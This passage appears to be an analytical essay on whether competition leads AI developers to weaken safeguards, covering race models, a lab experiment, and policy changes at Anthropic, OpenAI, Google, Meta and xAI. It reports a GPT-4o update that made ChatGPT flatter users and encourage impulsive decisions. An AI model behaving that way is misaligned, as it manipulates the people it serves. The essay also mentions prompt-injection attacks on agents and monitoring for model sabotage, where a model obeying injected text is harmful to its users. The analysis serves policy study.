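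*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and as more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on whether the number of companies is above or below that critical number. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can improve safety when there are few companies, because they then have enough for both speed and safety.

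Unlike in these catastrophes, when an attacker uses prompt injection to empty a customer's mailbox through one vendor's agent, the other vendors lose nothing. A vendor that protects its product therefore avoids its whole share of the loss, whatever its rivals do. The bleakest results about shared disasters don't apply to prompt injection, although the ordinary prisoner's dilemma does.

Armstrong and colleagues also have every team choose once, without seeing what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that react to each other over time. Each firm improves its technology at a steady pace until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The more advanced firm's progress creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

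Fudenberg and Koh compare the rate at which disaster might strike with the percentage rate at which a firm's profits would grow if it continued while its rival stood still. They prove that, if each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the disaster rate reaches the growth rate. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. The firms also never stop earlier than a monopolist would, so some of the risk would exist without competition.

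This restraint depends on quick information and trust. Both firms may race until disaster is certain if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, or if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can at first do harm, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

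Armstrong and colleagues find that information is dangerous, and Fudenberg and Koh find that it mostly helps, but they mean different kinds of information. A company has more reason to hurry if it knows that a rival is nearly as capable, and less if it sees that the rival has stopped. AI vendors can see immediately when a rival launches a product, but they learn about its injection protection only from tests and disclosures. An unspoken agreement to delay launches would therefore be easier to sustain than one to build better protection.

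### When rivals can cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, ask what would help companies escape such a dilemma. They use "cooperation" to mean that each company keeps investing an acceptable amount in safety because it expects the others to do the same. The companies can still compete on everything else.

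They identify five conditions that make this more likely, and most of them correspond to numbers in the vendors' game. Companies need to trust each other. They should have a lot to gain if all cooperate and a lot to lose if none does, which in the game means a large 30*s*. A company also shouldn't lose much by being the only one to wait, or gain much by being the only one to ship early. Both of these conditions require the 20 to be small. A common industry standard could help with trust, and buyers who insist on it would reduce what a vendor can gain by ignoring it.

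Askell and colleagues also consider why drug companies, which profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the game, this means *s* and *d* are high enough that protection is the better choice. They expect these incentives to be weaker for AI, since buyers know little about the systems, regulators find them hard to assess, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought them.

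An explicit agreement between vendors could also cause problems under competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists restrictions on output among the antitrust concerns that cooperation on safety can raise. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating, and quotes Anthropic asking US regulators in 2024 to explain what they permit. Two vendors that agreed to postpone their browsers would face more legal risk than two that exchanged reports of new attacks, since customers would have little reason to complain about the exchange.

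### Objections to the race models

Race models depend on a large reward for being first, and Askell and colleagues concede that AI may not offer one. Late entrants can copy the pioneer's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. Some studies of other markets find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Atlas may have gained such an advantage from the criticism of Comet. The AI race may also have no finish line. Companies would still want to stay ahead, but a company with a comfortable lead would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

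In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to AGI has these payoffs. It argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, because it raises several risks, the rewards may be smaller than people expect, and it makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, companies or governments that race are making a mistake, and better information might change their minds. The argument is weaker for a browser launch, where a vendor can gain customers quickly and the likely harm is much smaller.

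The conflict between safety and speed is also an assumption in these models. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, subtract a team's safety from its score. Protection against injection does conflict with speed, but only partly, because a well-protected agent can also work with fewer interruptions, as Claude Code does in auto mode. A vendor might therefore invest in protection to compete.

Many experts nevertheless take the danger seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and the experts put the chance that they would cause catastrophic harm at 16.6% on average. But the description the experts rated already stated that racing raises the risk of unsafe releases. Their ratings are opinions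 about how serious that effect is, not separate evidence that it exists.

### An experiment with an imaginary AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Their experiment builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who ignore safety move faster and save money but may suffer a setback.

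The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, after losing most of the others to time limits and a comprehension test. Participants played in anonymous pairs, each in the role of a technology company. In every round, the two players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player also earned 1 point per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

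The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The right-hand column below is calculated from these rules for a nine-round game. Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each.

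| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices after round one | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (Cohen's *d* = −0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10% group later. It chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two (*d* = 0.34 and 0.32), but 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

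The rules help explain why the 90% maximum deterred so few people. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single unsafe round out of nine is enough to win the race and carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Occasional risk-taking was therefore tempting in all three groups, even though both players would do badly if they kept it up.

The main findings come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing the data. The clearest is that players responded to their opponents. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In a different analysis, which accounts for differences between pairs in their general level of risk-taking, the ratio falls to 1.3 and is not quite statistically significant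 (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent response may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks throughout.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. This effect is barely significant when the analysis adjusts for the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.048) and not significant without that adjustment (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players who began with Unsafe also chose it more often later, though this association weakens in the fuller analyses.

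Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players who imitate successful strategies, one of which is to copy the opponent's last move. The simulation reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but it fits best when success hardly affects which strategies spread. It shows that copying could sustain unsafe play, but not that the participants were copying.

### How far the experiment applies to companies

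The experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. It would need a comparison group that played alone for the same rewards. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in every round whatever the opponent did, so some people might have chosen it even without a rival.

The experiment's participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, under rules they could read in full. Companies have boards, regulators, reputations, customers who might leave and employees who can refuse to take part. These differences mostly suggest that companies would be more careful. But in the experiment the player who took the risk also suffered the setback, whereas an AI vendor passes most of the loss from a successful attack to its customers. In the vendors' game, this corresponds to *s* = 1, and participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

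The finding most likely to apply to companies is that people match a rival's level of risk. Evidence for this goes beyond this experiment, since players of many other repeated games also copy their opponents. Players here were also more likely to be safe when their opponents had been safe.

### Vehicle inspections and software patches

Two studies measured how competition affected safety in real markets and reached opposite results. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. New facilities used leniency to win business, at least where rules limited competition on price. The study found an association, and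 areas with many facilities may differ in other ways, but the customers' behaviour makes competition a convincing explanation.

*Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora and colleagues, 2010) examines security flaws shared by several software vendors. Vendors released a patch sooner when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw, and also when the flaw affected vendors in unrelated markets. Vendors in unrelated markets don't compete for the same customers, but a patch from any one of them can show attackers where to look, which puts the other vendors' customers in more danger.

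The results differ because the customers wanted different things. A driver wants the car to pass inspection, knows immediately whether it has, and shares the harm from its pollution with everyone else. A facility that inspects strictly therefore loses business and gives the driver almost no benefit. A business with vulnerable software wants the patch because any attack would harm it directly. Once the flaw is public, the business can also see which vendors have fixed it.

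In the vendors' game, *d* was positive in the software market and negative in the inspection market. If leaving out a safeguard wins a vendor extra sales of 10, protection is more profitable only when 30*s* exceeds 30, which can't happen even if the vendor bears the entire loss (*s* = 1). More competition then makes matters worse, because customers who dislike the safeguard have more vendors to switch to.

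Injection protection has something in common with both markets. Users are the victims, as in the software market, so they have good reason to want protection. But they can rarely see how well a model resists attacks, and they do see confirmation prompts, which many of them switch off. Competition should therefore press vendors harder to fix flaws that researchers have published than to prevent attacks nobody has reported. It should also push vendors to remove confirmation prompts, which will do little harm if they replace them with a good classifier. Nobody has tested these predictions on AI products.

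Safeguards against misuse are closer to vehicle inspections. A user who wants help with a forbidden task benefits if the model complies and can tell immediately whether it has, while other people suffer the harm. Ordinary users are also annoyed when a filter refuses a harmless request, and can switch to a less strict competitor. If competition leads AI developers to weaken any safeguards, they will probably weaken those against misuse before those against prompt injection.

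## Have AI developers weakened safeguards because of competitors?

Anthropic has weakened at least its promises because of competitors. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and gave the likely behaviour of other developers as its main reason. Google's release of its first chatbot in 2023 and OpenAI's shortened safety tests are probably further examples. Safeguards also weakened in several other well-known cases, but nobody has shown that competition was the reason. Most of these cases concern safeguards against catastrophic misuse, or pre-release testing and reporting, and none concerns prompt injection.

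### What would show that rivals were the cause

A convincing case has to show that a safeguard existed, that the developer weakened it, and that rivals were the reason. Dated documents are usually enough to show that a safeguard got weaker. Showing the reason requires the developer's own words, internal records or testimony from people who were there. Timing alone is not enough, because a company can time its launch to beat a competitor by a day without skipping any tests.

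The evidence about developers' reasons varies in quality. When a developer publicly blames its competitors, the excuse is self-serving because it implies that the developer would be more careful if they were. Internal messages are more convincing because they weren't written for the public. Former employees know things that outsiders don't, though often only about their own team.

A company's promises and safeguards can also change independently. It can drop a commitment about future models while leaving every filter in place, or keep all its commitments while giving its testers less time.

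### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) describes the first version, from September 2023, as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of helping to make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, and if it could not do so in time, it would pause. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, includes filters that block help with biological weapons and protection against theft of the model's weights.

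Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, compare the earlier versions with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. These are the changes that matter most here:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pledge | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | No such pledge |
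| Starting point | Strict safeguards, which Anthropic may lower if a rival goes without them | Existing safeguards, which Anthropic must strengthen if it has a clear lead or if rivals are strict |
| Protecting weights from state-level attackers | A commitment for a future level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Model that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must explain in writing how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | This threshold no longer exists |
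| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall Risk Report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

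A race is most likely when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Neither commitment applies in that situation, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from both. Anthropic has also committed to match any rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but this does not require a delay.

In April 2026 Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. It kept that wording in the July version, where it writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic calls the addition a clarification, which is fair because it restates a freedom the company already had and creates no new duty.

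The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed. According to Williams and Freund, even the first version had an escape clause, which applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause to let it lower its safeguards whenever another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, although it promised in that case to press the US government to act.

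The main change in 2026 was therefore to the burden of proof. Previously, someone at Anthropic would have had to argue for lowering a safeguard because a rival lacked it, whereas now a stronger safeguard becomes obligatory only once someone shows that rivals are strict or far behind.

### Why Anthropic says it changed the policy

Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if it paused development to build safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that he saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

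In its announcement, Anthropic also gives reasons that have less to do with rivals. It found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. More powerful models are available by the time larger studies finish. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

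Williams and Freund also mention the justification that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

This case meets the test better than any other involving a written commitment. Anthropic removed a pledge it had made, and it names competitors as the reason in the policy itself. However, the pledge was about future models, and Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for what rivals might do rather than responding to a particular rival that had dropped its protections.

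### What critics reply

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Stopping to honor the old pledge would have signaled that the company took the danger seriously. If the company had broken the pledge, it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. They expect much less attention to follow a Risk Report that concludes the danger is too high but justifies release anyway.

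Williams and Freund also argue that if no company can realistically act alone, as Anthropic reasons, then regulation is the obvious remedy and Anthropic should have campaigned harder for it. They say it could also have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability, with little burden to itself. Because Anthropic sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress, they think it will be "grading its own homework" in most cases.

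They nevertheless came to a more favourable view. They consider three options for Anthropic if it failed to build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could openly drop the pledge and publish more about its decisions, which they prefer. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they think the public lost less than it seemed to.

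Their remaining worry is that some of the eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's might treat its retreat as permission to weaken their own without publishing anything in return. Competition could then weaken safeguards through imitation, even if no company feared losing customers.

Some of the new promises have produced results. Anthropic had set itself the goal of developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic made this judgement itself, by comparing the system with bounties run between April and September.

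### Earlier changes that don't meet the test

Anthropic had loosened its policy before, usually without mentioning competitors. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest round of evaluations had been three days late, and says the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The longer interval weakened the rule, but the explanation is credible, since evaluators who have to start again every three months have little time to improve their methods.

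In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic said it made the change because outsiders were more likely to misuse the model through a jailbreak than through an employee stealing the weights, and because few employees could manage such a theft. The change could have been a sincere correction, or Anthropic could have narrowed the requirement so that it could meet it in time for the launch. Anthropic did not mention rivals, and no internal record shows that they influenced the decision.

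### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

The difference between the old and new policies began to matter nine months after the rewrite. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in an amended share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The article credits a bot as co-author but quotes the filing directly. The threshold concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones.

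The company had revised the definition of this threshold in April and July. The July revision specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic later declared the threshold met, which counts against reading such changes as a way to avoid ever reaching it. Zinner also reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's private figures from the summer. The figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

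Under the policy in force until February, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and to protect its weights against state-level attackers. It now recommends both measures for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for signs of sabotage or theft, and systematically assess its models' behaviour. These measures are substantial, but Anthropic can carry on even if they prove inadequate.

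Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is clearly in the lead will probably not apply, because leading US developers are often only a few months apart, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The same article reports a delay that Anthropic chose to make although no rule required it. The company's prospectus also warns that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an admission that this has happened.

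### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

In April 2025, OpenAI added an explicit clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. The framework requires safeguards for models with "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If another developer releases a model at one of those levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

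OpenAI reasons that a safeguard achieves less once the same dangerous capability is available elsewhere. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a strict filter on ChatGPT inconveniences legitimate users and barely slows attackers. This reasoning is sound for a single developer, but several developers could each decide that their own adjustment adds little risk, and the combined risk could be large.

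OpenAI's wording limits how far a developer can lower its safeguards, because they must remain stronger than those of the rival it is responding to. Suppose three developers follow this wording and their safeguards score 9, 6 and 3 on a common scale. The developers at 9 and 6 could drop to just above 3, but the one at 3 could not use the clause because no rival is below it. Safeguards would therefore not keep falling indefinitely, but the least careful company could determine the level for everyone. No common scale exists, however, and a company can easily persuade itself that its safeguards are still better than a rival's.

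The clause weakened OpenAI's commitment on paper by allowing it to lower safeguards in response to rivals. By itself, the clause shows only that OpenAI expected such pressure, not that it lowered any safeguards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the same revision also dropped, in most cases, the promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models, which have had extra training that can bring out abilities a model does not normally show. OpenAI left this out of its own list of changes. Dropping the promise is a clearer loss of protection than the competitor clause, but OpenAI did not connect it with competitors.

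Google had added a broader condition two months earlier, in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. The framework describes certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and says that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt something similar. Unlike OpenAI, which has to meet several conditions before it can relax a requirement, Google did not list any such conditions.

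Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, has no clause about rivals but has a similar effect. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Once a competitor has released a model with the same ability, Meta's model is no longer unique, and Meta may have less reason to hold it back. xAI's framework of August 2025 lets the company release a model that exceeds a risk limit, regardless of what its rivals do, if the expected benefits outweigh the risks, for instance because the model would help defenders more than attackers.

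Anthropic's broadened escape clause came before all of these, in October 2024. Within about six months, the three leading US developers had each written into their policies that they might take fewer precautions if others did. That fits the theory in the previous section that a company's willingness to take precautions depends on what it expects other companies to do. It could also mean that policy staff read one another's documents and copied a sensible idea.

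### Google's response to ChatGPT

The best evidence from inside a company comes from Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google had similar technology but had kept it from the public, and it treated ChatGPT's success as an emergency. In January 2023 the *New York Times* described an internal presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products. Google also planned a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether such products were fair and ethical.

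Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public two months later. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former employees and saw internal documents. It reported that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled her staff's conclusion that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. She replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to her superiors, and that a group of senior leaders had then approved a limited experimental launch with extra guardrails.

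Google shortened its existing review process, and both documents and employees connect this with ChatGPT. The shorter review did not necessarily make Bard dangerous. Bard made embarrassing mistakes, but it was a text-only chatbot with no access to anyone's email or files.

In a February 2025 memo reported by *The Verge*, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff that competition had accelerated immensely. As part of the same argument, he complained that Google's products were overrun with filters and said the company could not go on building "nanny products". But nobody has identified a filter that Google removed because of the memo, and some of the filters he disliked may have blocked only harmless requests.

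### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous capabilities, down from several months. Eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper they thought it had become less thorough because OpenAI was under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. One person who had tested GPT-4 said the testing lasted six months, and testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week to test o3.

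OpenAI answered that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automated tests can run thousands of attempts overnight, but testers would have to work almost nine times as fast to find in one week what once took two months. The abilities that took longest to find are probably those that no existing automated test covered. METR, an outside group that examined o3, also noted that it had done so in a relatively short time.

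The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's main safety tests into one week to meet a May launch date. One employee said the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google, which was due to present new AI products the next day.

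That allegation is so far one side's claim in a lawsuit, but if internal documents support it, GPT-4o would become one of the clearest cases of competition weakening safeguards. The *Financial Times* report is stronger evidence because eight people gave the same account, but they were anonymous, and OpenAI disputes that less testing time meant less safety. OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing period, so it broke no rule. Competition probably shortened the tests, but it is uncertain how much protection was lost.

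### Late and missing safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later, on 16 April. The card's first version was short and gave few details of the safety tests. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all significant new models, and made similar promises at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. It said that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model beforehand, and that it intended to publish the card when the product became generally available. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which it denied.

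Calling the model experimental is a weak defence, since anyone could use it during those three weeks. But the delay in publishing the report doesn't by itself show that Google skipped any tests, and nobody at the company has said that a rival was the reason for it.

xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, after 42 days. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the release in public, one of them calling it reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It had also missed its own deadline in May for a final version of its safety framework, which appeared on the same day as the model card. Since xAI had published little before, it is hard to argue that competition weakened a practice it never had. A newcomer trying to catch up may simply not have built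 the teams that write such reports, and it may not have wanted to.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It said the model was not a frontier model and did not need one. This may be reasonable for a model that adds no new dangerous ability, but OpenAI did not show the evidence for its judgement.

In all of these cases, the public received information late or not at all. Haste is a plausible common cause, because a careful report takes time to write and customers rarely ask for one. None of the companies has given competition as its reason, though, and no leaked document or employee statement has shown that it was.

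### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The chatbot praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and then published an unusually detailed account of what had happened.

One cause was that OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Before release, the automated evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because of the positive results, and later called this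 the wrong decision.

The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily with the new version, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned against it. OpenAI therefore had a safeguard, its human testers, and overrode it. In these accounts, OpenAI wanted users to be satisfied and to return often. A company with no competitors would want that too, and neither account names a rival whose product forced the decision. OpenAI later said it would treat such problems in behaviour as reasons to block a launch, so its rules became stricter in this respect.

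### Zarkesh's letter and other insiders

Shaya Zarkesh was at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026. He worked on training models to operate computers and later led an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh 2026), an open letter published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, he writes that safety policies at Anthropic "have also given way in the name of competitive pressures", and gives two examples.

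Zarkesh worked at Anthropic when the company dropped its pledge to pause, but he does not claim to have taken part in the decision, and he adds no detail to what Anthropic has published. His testimony supports the company's explanation but does not independently prove it.

The other concerns zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps no copies of what business customers send to its models. This protects confidentiality but makes it harder to detect misuse that is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic records that one of its safety goals for 2026 was to study how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It then decided to drop zero retention, but later reversed that decision. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's prospectus discusses data retention problems with its model Fable, and that these problems were among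 the company's difficulties in a quarter when it struggled against OpenAI and others.

The sequence of events fits the pattern of the vehicle inspections in the previous section, since business customers notice immediately when a vendor keeps their data, while other people would suffer most of the harm from undetected misuse. But Zarkesh had left about three months before he called the reversal "recent", so he may not have been present for it, and no document from the decision is public.

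His more original point is that well-meaning employees can come to accept such changes for altruistic reasons. If they believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have reason to keep it ahead, and compromises become easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by the company's apparent reluctance to risk falling behind. He thinks it also has an incentive to stay pessimistic about its competitors, because the more it trusted them, the harder it would be to defend its own speed on grounds of safety. If he is right, Anthropic is responding partly to a view of its rivals that it has an incentive to keep negative.

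Zarkesh considers Anthropic's founding purpose sincere and credits the company with valuable research, important precedents for transparency and real sacrifices in recent months. This praise makes the letter more credible than a list of grievances would be, but his claim that Anthropic's overall effect on the world is hard to justify goes far beyond what he could have observed from his team.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He feared that it would, because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he warned the race could kill everyone, and that staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that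 developers may be racing towards catastrophe. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and arrived after the February change, so his statement doesn't contradict Zarkesh's about the pledge, but it does suggest that an alarmed employee saw no corner-cutting in his own work.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote in a letter that the "world is in peril" from several connected crises, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. He also described constant pressure within the organisation to set aside what matters most, but did not say that it came from competitors. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, complained when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Like Sharma's letter, his complaint is evidence that priorities changed, but not of why they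 changed. Anthropic says it is acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Fortune.

### Other explanations

A developer may relax a rule because it has learnt that the risk is smaller than it feared. Anthropic did this in 2024, when it decided that a certain level of autonomy in a model should only trigger further checks and did not require ASL-3 safeguards. This does not explain why Anthropic relaxed its pledge to pause. Anthropic said that the evidence had become more ambiguous and that it could no longer argue strongly that its models posed little biological risk, which is a reason for more caution.

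Unworkable rules are a better explanation, but they don't explain why Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop if it could not build the required safeguards. Anthropic had to judge whether models had crossed lines that no test could locate precisely. Two weeks before it published version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that ruling out one of its research thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had good reason to rewrite such rules, but it could have attached the same pledge to clearer thresholds. The impossibility of building some safeguards is not a sufficient explanation either, because the pledge already covered that case. Stopping was unacceptable because others would continue, so this explanation also depends on competitors.

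Anthropic was also under political pressure. It mentions an "anti-regulatory political climate", and it published version 3.0 on the day Amodei met the US defence secretary, who was threatening the company for refusing to let the military use Claude for certain purposes. CNN quoted a source who said the two matters were unrelated. This is plausible, because the dispute was about what customers may do with Claude, and a complete rewrite of the policy must have begun well before that meeting. The wider climate had an indirect effect, because Anthropic could have kept its pledge without fear of being overtaken if the government had bound all developers to the same rules.

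The hardest part is separating the effect of competition from what the companies want anyway. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, counts version 3.0 among a series of choices that includes enormous spending on computing power and on speeding up AI research. Amodei responded by listing decisions that cost the company money for the sake of safety, such as its very strict biological filters and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people have signed a public statement about Anthropic's risk-taking. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter, led the statement, and Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

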